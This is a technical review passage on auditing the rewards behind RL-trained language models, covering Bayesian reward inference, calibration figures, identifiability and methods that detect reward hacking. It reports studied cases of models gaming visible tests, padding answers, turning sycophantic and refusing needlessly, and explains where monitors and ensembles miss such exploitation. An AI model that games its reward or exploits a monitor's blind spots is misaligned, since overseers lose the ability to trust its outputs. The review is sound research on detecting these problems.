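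Many of the pairs probably contain little information about toxicity. The original models wrote toxic text for at most about 26% of the high-risk prompts. Suppose 26% of the pairs contain a toxic text from the original model, the trained model's texts are all harmless, and the oracle has no preference between two harmless texts. The oracle would then agree with the labels in all of the toxic pairs and half of the rest, or 63% of pairs. The inferred reward agreed with the labels in 75% of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter model.

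The real oracle gives a continuous score, so it can score one harmless text above another, and PPO may have raised that score even where nothing was toxic. This could explain some or all of the difference between 63% and 75%. Any remainder would come from traces of training unrelated to the oracle. Scoring the same pairs with the classifier would separate the two explanations and take almost no compute, but the results tables don't include those scores.

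The results table is at least consistent with this worry. On the 1-billion-parameter model, pairwise accuracy falls only from 0.752 for toxicity to 0.725 for helpfulness, but the AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.70. The inferred reward therefore identified the trained model's text almost as well in the helpfulness experiment, but was much worse at distinguishing what the oracle valued. Some of the fall in AUROC may arise because texts divide less naturally into helpful and unhelpful than into toxic and non-toxic.

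Patel and colleagues tested the effect of uninformative pairs by keeping the number of pairs fixed and varying the share in which the original text was toxic and the trained model's text was not. As that share fell, every method recovered a reward further from the oracle's, and when very few such pairs were left, their own method was sometimes worse than the baselines. If the data mostly contain pairs of harmless texts, a method that concentrates on near-ties will concentrate on those pairs.

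Patel and colleagues also prove that adding stricter requirements on failures leaves fewer rewards that fit the data. The proof is correct but doesn't establish that the remaining rewards are closer to the true reward. If the trained model wrote the worse text in a pair, a stricter requirement on that pair pushes the inferred reward further towards the mistake. They acknowledge that their method may misread an ambiguous preference as an error, and this could be why the version without oracle labels drifted away from the oracle.

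Bou and colleagues rely on the Bradley–Terry curve to account for the trained model's mistakes. This works for random mistakes, which cancel out over many pairs, but the calculation will treat a consistent difference in style as something the oracle rewards.

At the other extreme, training on a reward may barely change a model's behaviour, which limits how much of the reward an audit can recover from that behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment in which reinforcement learning had barely changed the models' toxicity. The reward they inferred from the 70-million-parameter model then labelled every sentence non-toxic and classified no better than chance.

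### The calibration figures

The abstract in the conference proceedings describes the recovered objective as "well-calibrated", which matters because the audit is supposed to show how far its own results can be trusted. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance turn out as predicted. Bou and colleagues measure calibration with the Brier score and with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bands and averages the difference between predicted and observed frequencies.

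The pairwise Brier scores cannot be right if they were computed from the same predictions as the pairwise accuracies. When the inferred reward misranks a pair, it gives the preferred text less than a 50% chance, so the squared error for that pair is at least 0.25. An accuracy of 0.752 means 24.8% of the pairs are misranked, and these alone contribute at least 0.062 to the average, which is more than the reported score of 0.053. Averaging over the posterior doesn't explain the discrepancy, because a Gaussian is symmetric and the averaged probability stays on the same side of 50% as the prediction from the mean weights.

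| Oracle and model | Misranked pairs | Lowest possible Brier score | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1B | 24.8% | 0.062 | 0.053 |
| Toxicity, 8B | 22.7% | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| Helpfulness, 1B | 27.5% | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Helpfulness, 8B | 27.1% | 0.068 | 0.050 |

To get the lowest possible Brier score, the model would have to give every misranked pair a chance of almost exactly 50% and every other pair 100%. Those predictions would be badly calibrated, since the pairs at 50% would all turn out the same way. For calibrated predictions, the Brier score can't be lower than half the share of misranked pairs. That bound is 0.124 for the first row, more than twice the reported figure. The two helpfulness runs also have the worst accuracies and the best Brier scores, which is odd.

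Bou and colleagues mention that they use Platt scaling, without giving further detail. Platt scaling takes a score s, here the reward gap, and converts it to a probability with a fitted curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + b)))

Platt scaling fits the numbers a and b to known outcomes. If b is zero and a is positive, a misranked pair stays below 50% and the lower limit still applies. If b is positive, some misranked pairs move above 50% and the limit no longer holds, so Platt scaling could in principle produce such scores.

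A positive b could result from always putting the trained model's text first in the pair. Every outcome would then be the same, and the best fit would raise b until every pair had a probability close to 100%, so the Brier score would be close to zero even for a useless reward. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reported Brier scores are all larger than the matching ECEs (0.053 against 0.043 for toxicity on the 1-billion-parameter model). If every outcome were 1, the ECE as usually computed would be the average of 1 − P, and the Brier score would be the average of (1 − P)², which can't be larger.

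The accuracies and the Brier scores may come from different sets of pairs, or the Brier scores may compare the predictions with probabilities derived from the oracle's scores instead of with the labels. In the second case, the Brier scores would be useful, but they wouldn't measure whether the predictions match the labels. Until we know how the pairwise figures were calculated, they are not evidence of calibration.

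The probabilities before scaling were probably overconfident. In an appendix, Bou and colleagues report that the entropy of the pairwise predictions shrinks towards zero over the rounds, with a median near zero from the third round on, so at least half of the predictions were almost certain. To be calibrated with an accuracy of 75%, nearly all the others would have to be close to 50%, but they describe the whole distribution as contracting towards zero. With a quarter of the pairs misranked, the contraction looks more like the mean-field approximation and the fixed temperature producing more certainty than the evidence supports than a sign that ambiguity has gone, as they interpret it.

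The single-text figures don't have this contradiction. On toxicity, the ECE was 0.094 with the smaller Llama model and 0.052 with the larger. But if Platt scaling produced these figures, they reflect the fitted curve as much as the posterior. Such a curve can also calibrate a weak reward's scores, and Bou and colleagues observe that some smaller models looked "calibrated but uninformative". Fitting it also requires single texts that the oracle has labelled, which an auditor of an unknown objective wouldn't have.

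### Training a new policy on the inferred reward

In the third stage of the audit, Bou and colleagues test whether the inferred reward works as a training signal. They train the original model with PPO, using the mean of the final posterior as the reward. They then compare this run with the one that used the classifier as the reward, on the average reward during training, how far the policy moves from the original model, and how often it writes toxic text on held-out high-risk prompts. They count the audit as successful if the two runs behave alike.

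Over five runs, training with the posteriors from the second round onwards reduced toxicity about as much as training with the classifier did. Only the first-round posterior led the policy to collapse into sentence fragments. The comparison covered toxicity but not helpfulness, where the recovered reward was weakest.

The toxicity rate is the most informative of the three measures. The average reward rises in any successful training run, even if the policy is exploiting the reward, and the distance from the original model depends partly on the penalty. The toxicity rate shows that the inferred reward discourages toxic text, but many other rewards would do that too, including ones that differ from the classifier on most harmless text. The comparison also uses only the posterior mean, so it doesn't test the posterior's spread.

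The other two studies ran similar comparisons and give figures. Patel and colleagues retrained SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters, and reached a toxicity rate of about 6% with their failure-aware reward, 9% with a standard inferred reward and 4% with the oracle. Joselowitz and colleagues averaged over 15 runs and measured the chance of toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Training reward | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
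|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Inferred reward, after ineffective training | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The inferred reward did as well as the original on the 70-million-parameter model, since the difference between 6.7% and 6.2% is smaller than the variation between runs. The match on the larger model is weak evidence that the method works, because the original reward had barely reduced toxicity there. The last row shows that using a failed recovery can do harm, since training the smaller model on the reward inferred from an ineffective run made it more toxic than it was before training.

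All these comparisons require the reward that the audit is supposed to discover. An outside auditor doesn't have it and may not know which behaviour to count. Bou and colleagues call the third stage optional and regard the first two as a lighter audit that needs no retraining, but when a model's objective is unknown, an auditor can't make the comparison with the oracle at all.

It is still a reasonable way to test the method, provided the auditors don't know the answer. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an auditing game built around a model with a hidden objective. The organisers of such a game could withhold the oracle from the auditors and use it to grade the reward they infer.

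In a real audit, the auditor could instead compare the retrained policy with the model under audit, since both are available. The comparison could cover length, topics, refusals and style as well as toxicity. A clear mismatch would show that the inferred reward is missing something, or that the retraining differed from the original training. A close match would be weaker evidence, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour on the prompts the auditor tries.

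## How does the audit notice that a reward model is being exploited?

An auditor who suspects exploitation has to examine the policy's current outputs, because training may have moved them far from the outputs the oracle judged. The auditor samples recent outputs and computes the mean and standard deviation of each one's reward under the posterior. Researchers often call exploitation "reward hacking", the name used in most of the work below.

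### Disagreement and width

Suppose the reward model scores a padded answer 4 points above a short one, while the posterior mean puts the padded answer 1 point below, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two estimates are ten standard deviations apart, so the posterior gives very little probability to rewards that agree with the reward model, and the auditor has found an error.

The second signal is a wide posterior, like the one for the padded response in the quality-and-length example. A wide posterior neither supports nor contradicts a high score from the reward model, so when a policy gets high scores on such outputs, the auditor should ask the oracle about them next.

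The auditor first has to put the reward model's scores and the posterior's reward estimates on the same scale. A reasonable way is to take the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, then rescale the reward model's differences to fit the posterior's on ordinary outputs.

The audit detects exploitation as a trend over training, whereas a single suspicious output shows only that the reward model is misspecified. If the reward model's average score keeps rising while the posterior mean stays flat or falls, the policy is gaining from the reward model's errors. If the posterior also widens, the policy is leaving the region that the labels cover.

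Disagreement between the posterior and the reward model is informative only if the posterior comes from judgements that are independent of the reward model. If the audit instead infers the posterior from the behaviour of a policy trained on the reward model, the posterior will tend to reproduce whatever flaws the policy learned. An auditor can then detect exploitation only by examining what the inferred reward favours.

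### An idle player with a high predicted score

Researchers used wide posteriors to detect an exploiting policy in video games before anyone tried the idea on language models. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) inferred rewards for Atari games from 12 ranked recordings of play, which give 66 comparisons. Their method, Bayesian REX, has almost the same structure as the method Bou and colleagues later used. A fixed network turns each screen into 64 numbers, the reward is a weighted sum of them, and the Bradley–Terry model links rewards to preferences. With only 64 weights, they could use Markov chain Monte Carlo, and drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. The older Bayesian approach has to solve the game again for every candidate reward, so one sample would have taken more than ten hours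 of training.

Brown and colleagues used the sampled reward weights to evaluate whole policies. Because the reward is linear, an auditor who has measured a policy's average features once can compute its expected reward under every sample with a single matrix multiplication. They reported the mean of these predictions and the 5th percentile, a pessimistic figure that 95% of the samples exceed.

In Beam Rider, a shooting game, four partly trained policies had predicted means between 17.1 and 57.6, in the same order as their true scores. Longer games also had higher true scores, so the team suspected that the inferred reward might give a small reward for every step survived. They tested a policy that never acts. It scored zero but survived until the emulator stopped the game after 99,994 steps, and its predicted mean was 102.5, the highest of all. Its 5th percentile was −1,557, compared with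 7.9 for the weakest trained policy.

The idle policy looked good by its mean predicted reward, but the wide spread in its predictions revealed the exploit. Much of that spread comes from the length of the game, though, because predicted reward adds up over steps. The same uncertainty per step produces 34 times as much spread in a game that is 34 times as long. Per step, the distance from the mean to the 5th percentile was only about twice as large for the idle policy as for the best trained one.

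The results for Breakout, a game of hitting bricks with a ball, are less clear. One of the policies in the table was trained on the most probable reward, and another never releases the ball.

| Breakout policy | True score | Mean, before | 5th percentile, before | Mean, after | 5th percentile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest partly trained | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Best partly trained | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
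| Trained on most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the team added any rankings, the pessimistic estimate was lowest for the policy that played best by far. It was also higher for the idle policy than for the weakest player that tried. Brown and colleagues suggest this was because the best recorded game had scored only 32 points, so the original rankings couldn't rule out that a player should hit only the lower bricks. They then ranked one game by the strong policy above the original 12 and one game by the idle policy below them, which was enough to correct both estimates (see the "after" columns).

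A wide posterior is a reason to ask for labels. If auditors treated it as proof of exploitation, they would reject good behaviour whenever it was new.

Another test used games played by people, all of the same length, so survival time couldn't affect the ranking. One person pretended to play Beam Rider, moving and firing while trying not to hit anything. The posterior mean ranked this game (8.4) below one played honestly but poorly (10.7) and above one in which the player sought out enemy bullets (6.6). The true scores have the same order, so the mean alone would have been enough for this audit.

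### The marker test

Bou and colleagues tested on text whether a wide posterior can reveal exploitation. They inserted irrelevant keywords, which they call markers, into 20% to 50% of the cases and checked whether the posterior was wider for those cases than for clean ones. They describe the markers as part of the prompts in one place and part of the outputs in another. The model was Llama-3.2-1B, trained to avoid toxicity.

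| Signal | AUROC for marked against clean |
|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier's score | 0.55–0.58 |
| Posterior mean reward | 0.63–0.70 |
| Posterior variance of the reward | 0.86–0.88 |

Bou and colleagues conclude that auditing the uncertainty of an inferred objective works better than checking outputs for safety. The variance clearly finds the marked cases, but the other two rows are weak baselines. An irrelevant keyword doesn't make a text more toxic, so a good toxicity classifier should score close to 0.5 here.

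The posterior mean's better result is arguably a fault, because it indicates that the inferred reward shifts when irrelevant keywords appear, while the oracle's score barely changes. An auditor who compared the classifier with the posterior mean on these texts would see some disagreement and might blame the classifier for the posterior's error.

The test also involves no exploitation, since no reward model rewards the markers and no policy has learned to use them. It measures how well an auditor can spot strange text. If most preferred texts in the labelled pairs had contained the markers, the posterior would have learned to reward them, probably with little uncertainty, and an auditor looking for high variance would have missed them. Length is a shortcut that could be missed in the same way, because ordinary preference data contain many long preferred answers.

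### What the variance measures

Bou and colleagues also compared the variance with the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which measures how unusual a text is relative to how much the data vary in each direction. The correlation was 0.989. They take this as confirmation that the variance reliably flags unfamiliar inputs, and it does. But an auditor can compute the distance without any labels, so it is unclear what the variance adds.

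The formula suggests that it adds little. Because the mean-field posterior treats the weights as independent, the variance of a text's reward is

Var[R(o)] = σ₁²φ₁(o)² + σ₂²φ₂(o)² + … + σ_d²φ_d(o)²

The features are on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a spread of 1 over the training texts. If they are also uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average training text is

D²(o) = φ₁(o)² + φ₂(o)² + … + φ_d(o)²

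Both formulas add up the same squares, so they can rank texts differently only if some weights have larger variances than others. Before the auditor sees any labels, the prior gives every weight the same variance, so the variance of the reward is a constant times D².

Labels change the variances roughly as follows, where σ₀² is the prior variance, p is the predicted chance of the preferred text and the sum runs over all the pairs:

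1/σ_j² = 1/σ₀² + α² Σ p(1 − p)(Δφ_j)²

Squaring the feature differences removes the information about which text won. The oracle's verdicts affect the variance only through p, which depends on the fitted weights. The variance therefore depends much more on which texts the auditor paired than on which ones the oracle preferred.

A rough calculation suggests that the correlation between the reward variance and D² would be near 1 whether or not the labels were useful. If the squared features are independent and equally variable, the correlation is 1/√(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weight variances divided by their mean. A correlation of 0.989 corresponds to a c of 0.15. Even if the labels had narrowed some weights far more than others, giving a c of 0.5, the correlation would still be 0.89. Features in a real language model are correlated, so these numbers are only a guide.

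A distance measure would therefore probably also have scored close to 0.86–0.88 on the marker test, but the comparison doesn't include one. Adding it would take almost no compute, since the distances already exist. Another check that needs little compute would be to refit the posterior after choosing the winner of each pair at random. If the variance still separated marked from clean cases equally well, the oracle's judgements would have contributed nothing to the result.

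If the auditor keeps the full covariance matrix, the Bayesian calculation can show uncertainty that a measure of distance to the training texts misses, because the variance depends on how far a new comparison is from those the oracle has judged. Suppose the training texts include both short good answers and long bad ones, but the oracle has never compared one kind with the other. A long bad answer is ordinary by the distance measure, but the full posterior is still uncertain about how the two kinds compare, because no judgement bears on that comparison. The mean-field approximation hides much of this uncertainty, as it did in the quality-and-length example.

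### A policy that wrote fragments

Bou and colleagues observed one case of exploitation, but the exploited reward was the one the audit had inferred. When they trained a policy on the posterior mean from the first of five rounds, its answers to toxic prompts broke down. The answers were off topic by epoch 40. By epoch 100, one complete continuation was "Edit. And" and another was a nonsense word with some punctuation. These fragments contain nothing toxic, and the inferred reward apparently scored them well. Policies trained on the posteriors from later rounds wrote fluent continuations that stayed on topic.

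Ordinary accuracy may not have predicted the collapse. One passage of the paper suggests that the collapse involved the single-round posterior, which the paper compares with a five-round one. If so, the reward that failed ranked pairs about as accurately as the one that worked. However, the average epistemic uncertainty on single texts was 0.127 for one round and 0.068 for five. This is some evidence that a wide posterior can help predict problems before training begins.

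The evidence would be stronger if it showed high variance on the fragments themselves. Bou and colleagues report samples and toxicity rates for the collapsing run but don't track the variance of its outputs. A rise in variance before the text collapsed into fragments would show that the signal works during training. Without that evidence, a simpler explanation remains possible. The first round had only a fifth of the pairs, so its mean was probably a worse estimate, and a poor mean is enough to mislead a policy.

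### When all the plausible rewards share a mistake

Besides monitoring the uncertainty, developers can build it into training, so that a policy gains less from scores the evidence doesn't support. Bou and colleagues mention that Yang and colleagues trained Bayesian reward models in 2024 to limit over-optimisation during RLHF. More of the published work uses ensembles of reward models than Bayesian ones.

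Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that a policy trained to satisfy one reward model often does no better according to another trained on the same data, as one would expect if the policy were exploiting errors specific to the first model. Combining the models' scores reduced the problem. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model.

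Some exploitation survived even with the more varied ensembles, because all the members made similar errors. When every member overvalues the same property, the members agree and the ensemble's measured uncertainty is low. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging reward models, summarises several attempts to make ensembles more varied or reduce the compute they need. One gives a shared network many separate output layers. Another fine-tunes small add-on modules (LoRA) for each member, which reduced exploitation more than separate output layers alone.

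A more recent experiment gives a sense of how much exploitation survives. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in three settings where policies are known to exploit reward models: sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees; response length; and code that games the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

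| Measure | Before training | One reward model | Average of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 219 |
| Test-gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% |

Averaging several reward models prevented about half of the increase in sycophancy and 61% of the increase in length, but only 31% of the increase in test gaming. Beigi and colleagues also tested a method that looks for weaknesses where reward models disagree. It did worse than their own approach, and they attribute this to biases that both of its reward models had learned from the training data.

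Any method that relies on uncertainty has to assume that errors and uncertainty occur together. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward's error is at most some increasing function of the disagreement within an ensemble and the disagreement among annotators. Training that discounts uncertain rewards reduced exploitation by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. Singha also reports good results on simulated robots, but neither test involved language models.

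Disagreement can miss exploitation of a reward model. In language models, for example, annotators and the reward models trained on their choices tend to share a bias about length, so both kinds of disagreement are small where the error is large. Breakout shows the opposite pattern, with a very wide posterior over rewards for the policy that played best.

An audit based on labels can detect errors that an ensemble trained on the original data would miss, because the audit's posterior comes from the oracle's fresh judgements. If those judgements include comparisons where a short correct answer beats a long wrong one, the posterior can be narrow and still disagree with the reward model. The error then shows up as a gap between the reward model's score and the posterior mean.

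### Reading the reward model's internal state

Beigi and colleagues looked for exploitation inside the reward model after noticing that its score stops being useful near the top of its range. Above 0.85, genuine and exploitative answers overlap almost completely. In the sample they plotted, that range held 32 genuine and 74 exploitative answers for sycophancy, 10 and 109 for length, and 2 and 303 for code.

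Beigi and colleagues' detector is a classifier that takes as input the reward model's last internal representation, the list of numbers from which the reward model computes its score. They trained the classifier to tell genuine answers from exploitative ones written by a language model that was trained to score highly while escaping detection. They then compared three judges on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with scores above 0.85. The table gives the average score each judge gave, where higher means more likely to be genuine.

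| Judge | Genuine answers | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's own score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Classifier on the internal representation | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's representation apparently contains information that is missing from its single output number. The middle row matters for an audit from labels because the oracle is often a strong model reading the text. GPT-4 separated the two groups, though less sharply than the classifier did.

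The classifier's AUROC averaged 0.82 over the three settings. At its chosen threshold, it wrongly flagged between 4.4% and 6.8% of genuine answers and missed between 5.2% and 8.6% of exploitative ones. The AUROC and these error rates can't describe the same answers, because error rates this low imply a higher AUROC. The classifier ranks a genuine and an exploitative answer correctly whenever both fall on the correct side of the threshold, so the AUROC for length should be at least 0.956 × 0.932, or 0.89, but the reported value is 0.79. The other two settings have the same problem. The AUROC may come from a harder or broader set of answers, in which case it is the safer figure to rely on.

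The classifier could also have learned to recognise who wrote an answer, because its genuine examples were preferred answers from the preference data and its exploitative ones came from a trained model. Beigi and colleagues tested a different possible shortcut, checking whether an answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. When they reversed that relationship, the average AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so the classifier doesn't depend on it. They didn't test for authorship, for example by using genuine and exploitative answers from the same model.

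There is some evidence that the classifier detects more than authorship. When Beigi and colleagues reduced the reward for answers it flagged during training, Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate ended at 36.4%, close to the 34.1% before training, and the model was almost as helpful as after ordinary training.

For an audit, it matters more how well a detector works on kinds of exploitation it hasn't seen. Classifiers trained on sycophancy detected length exploitation, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from test gaming was poor, at 0.55 to 0.62. The classifier is therefore useful mainly for detecting known problems and similar ones. It also requires the reward model to stay fixed during training, and it needs access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

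The experiments also suggest that a reward model should be audited more than once during training. In the sycophancy runs, the reward model's score and true performance rose together for a long time before they diverged. In the length runs, true performance peaked early and then declined while the score kept rising. In the code runs, the two diverged earliest, and true performance fell below its starting level. A single audit soon after training begins could miss the sycophancy, while one at the end would be too late to prevent the model from gaming tests.

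### Working backwards from an exploiting policy

Beigi and colleagues' second paper, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026), addresses the case in which the auditor has only the finished policy. They compare the policy with the model from before training, as Bou and colleagues do, but infer one reward instead of a distribution. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained policy and four from the earlier model, and train a network to pick out the trained policy's answer. They show that, under the usual assumptions about how RLHF changes a policy, the score that best solves this task is the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The network reads the prompt as well as the answer, and it isn't limited to a weighted sum of fixed features.

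The method was tested on policies trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and the true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The results don't support the introduction's claim of at least 0.89 in every case.) The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. Exploitation would occur among the top-scoring answers, and about nine in ten of the answers in one reward's top tenth were also in the other's.

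To find flaws in the inferred reward, the team used a sparse autoencoder to split it into contributions from individual features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses an internal representation as a few active features out of a large set. In examples of known exploitation, the team marked the features that contributed unusually much to the reward. They found 22 such features for length, which they grouped as verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For needless refusal, they found 19, including stock refusals, hedging and appeals to safety.

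The audit then uses the total contribution of the marked features to detect exploitation. The table shows how well this total, the reward model's own score, and a simple rule designed for each setting separate exploitative answers from ordinary ones, measured by AUROC.

| Kind of exploitation | Reward model's score | Simple rule | *IR³* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial proxy for a known reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
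| Length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Needless refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The reward model's score does better here than in the test on answers scoring above 0.85 because these answers cover a wider range of scores, and exploitative answers tend to score highly. According to the abstract, the method also identifies exploitative features with more than 90% precision, but the tables don't include that figure. They do include the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting exploitative answers, which is 0.78 to 0.84 and roughly equals the average precision over all thresholds.

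Beigi and colleagues write that the method finds these patterns without being told what to look for, but it starts from about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploitation. They acknowledge that this limits it to problems someone has already recognised. A wide posterior needs no such examples, which is its main advantage for finding exploits nobody has anticipated.

*IR³* also returns no measure of uncertainty, so an auditor can't tell whether a different reward would explain the policy's answers equally well.

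## Can more labels single out one reward function?

More labels rule out some of the rewards that fit the oracle's judgements, but others would remain even with unlimited labels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which rewards remain for several kinds of data. It puts two rewards in the same group if they would produce the same data. Unlimited data single out one group but cannot separate the rewards within it. This is often harmless. If every reward in the group would train the same policy, a developer who only wants that policy can use any of them.

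### Offsets that no comparison reveals

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they can't detect a constant added to every text's reward. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge who compares complete episodes and whose temperature the auditor knows. For one-turn answers, their theorem implies that unlimited comparisons determine the reward function except for this constant and the rewards of texts that can never occur.

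Their judge may compare any two episodes, including ones that start differently. But annotators of language models normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so a reward can add a different constant for each prompt without changing their choices. For example, adding five points to every answer to a medical question changes none of them. The bonus also doesn't change the trained policy, because a policy only chooses among answers to the prompt it receives.

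The offset matters when scores are compared across prompts. A developer who keeps only answers scoring above 3 as training data would keep far more medical answers with the first reward than with the second. No audit based on same-prompt comparisons could determine which selection is right.

Bou and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the prompt. Their reward therefore has no prompt offsets, and their posterior includes no uncertainty about offsets. They classify single texts with one threshold for all prompts, which works only if scores are comparable between prompts. Comparability is a reasonable assumption for toxicity, since their classifier scores only the continuation. Helpfulness scores may well vary with the prompt, which could be another reason for the weak single-text results on helpfulness.

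A different kind of question could determine the offsets. Skalse and colleagues show that the constant disappears if the judge can also compare an episode with an empty one, whose reward is zero by definition. For a language model, the auditor could ask the oracle whether an answer is better than no answer, and give "no answer" a reward of zero on every prompt.

### The size of a reward gap

An oracle that makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one that never makes them. Suppose three answers to a prompt have rewards of 1.2, 1 and 0 under one candidate, and 10, 1 and 0 under another. An oracle that always picks the better answer makes the same choices under both. With α = 1, a noisy oracle would pick the first answer over the second 55% of the time under the first candidate and more than 99.9% of the time under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, unlimited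 noisy comparisons reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards if the auditor knows the form and level of the noise, whereas noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards.

The sizes of the rewards matter because a policy is a mixture of answers. A policy that always gives the second answer earns 1 under either candidate. One that gives the first and third answers half the time each earns 0.6 under the first candidate and 5 under the second. Which policy is better therefore depends on the candidate, even though both candidates rank the answers in the same order.

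A linear reward removes most of this freedom. If the pairs are varied enough, the order alone determines the ratios between the weights, leaving only their common scale undetermined. The Bradley–Terry calculation still returns a definite scale, even when the labels don't determine one. Suppose the reward has a single weight, every pair differs by one unit, and the better text always wins. With α = 1 and a prior variance of 1, the most probable weight is 2.8 after 50 pairs and 6.6 after 5,000. The extra labels are consistent with the first 50, and the weight grows only because the calculation allows for occasional mistakes and the labels contain none. This could easily happen when the oracle is an exact checker, so an auditor who uses one should report the ratios between weights and ignore their size.

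### What a policy's behaviour leaves open

The same offsets arise when an audit infers the reward from behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that earn a bonus for choosing randomly, which makes their behaviour vary smoothly with the reward. They prove that even someone who knows such an agent's policy exactly can choose one number freely for each situation the agent may face, and that each set of numbers gives a different reward with the same policy.

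With 1,000 prompts and five possible answers to each, there are 5,000 rewards to find. The probabilities of the five answers must add up to one, so each prompt supplies only four independent facts, or 4,000 in total. More labels therefore can't determine the remaining 1,000 unknowns, which are the offsets, one per prompt.

In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy plays the part of the randomness bonus. If training reaches its optimum, the reward of an answer y to a prompt x is

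r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x)

where π is the trained policy, π_ref the reference policy, τ the strength of the penalty and c(x) the free offset. Suppose training triples the probability of one answer and halves that of another. The first answer then has the higher reward, by τ × log 6, or 1.79τ. An auditor who doesn't know τ learns the ratios between gaps but not their size.

An auditor who can run both models can also compute the formula's ratio for any text, not only sampled answers. This could provide further evidence from, for example, a short correct answer and a long wrong one written for the purpose. But the formula assumes that training reached its optimum, and training may never have sampled anything like the auditor's text. In that case, a ratio close to 1 might not mean that the reward for that text is neutral.

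When conversations have several turns, more reward functions can explain the same policy. For example, if a policy often asks a clarifying question before it answers, the reward might give points for the question, or it might give nothing for the question and more for the better answer that follows. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can separate immediate from later reward, and recover the reward up to a single constant, by watching agents with the same reward under two different discount rates (how much later rewards count) or in sufficiently different environments. Here, the auditor could look at a policy trained on the same reward in conversations that end after one reply. If it still asks the question, the reward gives points for the question itself. Neither method helps with prompt offsets in one-turn tasks, where there is no later reward to separate.

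For the same reason, an auditor should be careful about applying a reward inferred in one environment to another. Skalse and colleagues prove that some kinds of data leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the second environment responds differently from the first. Their proof covers rewards that depend on both an action and what happens after it, so it applies more naturally to agents that use tools than to single answers.

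### Features that always move together

More labels can separate quality from length only if the quality gap differs from the length gap in some pairs. Liu and colleagues state that, for a linear reward, comparisons identify only the directions in weight space that change the reward gap in at least one pair. In the quality-and-length example, shifting weight from quality to length changes no pair's reward gap, so the comparisons don't identify the difference between the two weights.

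Each pair can inform at most one direction, so an audit with 500 pairs and 2,048 features would leave at least 1,548 directions exactly as uncertain as they were under the prior.

In practice, features seldom move together perfectly, so labels can usually separate them, but this may take many labels. If quality and length fail to move together in one pair out of a hundred, only about 100 of 10,000 random pairs help. An auditor working from labels can write such pairs and ask the oracle to label them. An auditor working from sampled behaviour can choose the prompts but not the answers, and would have to hope that some prompts lead the two models to write texts that differ in a way that separates the features.

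### What the log-determinant measures

Bou and colleagues regard a steady fall in the log-determinant of the posterior covariance as "concrete evidence that non-identifiability is being reduced". They treat a rise as a sign of conflicting evidence or a wrong model.

The method's mean-field formula for the weight variances makes both readings doubtful. Each new pair adds a multiple of p(1 − p) to a weight's precision, so the precision never falls. The log-determinant therefore can't rise from one round to the next, whatever the oracle prefers, unless the fitting has stopped too early.

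The variance can fall even further when the labels are random. If the oracle in the quality-and-length example had tossed a coin and preferred the first response in 25 of the 50 pairs, the predicted chance of that preference would be 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. The variance in the direction where both weights rise together would then have fallen to 0.038, compared with 0.087 with the real labels.

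Judging the size of the fall also requires the number of weights and the prior variance, and Bou and colleagues report neither. With a mean-field posterior, the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the variances, so dividing it by the number of weights gives the logarithm of their geometric mean, which is the average used here. The figures below assume a prior variance of 1 and a feature map that keeps the model's whole internal representation, which has 2,048 numbers for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

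| Oracle, model and rounds | Log-determinant | Average variance per weight | Single-text AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1B, one round | −196 | 0.91 | 0.795 |
| Toxicity, 1B, five rounds | −897 | 0.65 | 0.832 |
| Toxicity, 8B, five rounds | −1285 | 0.73 | 0.916 |
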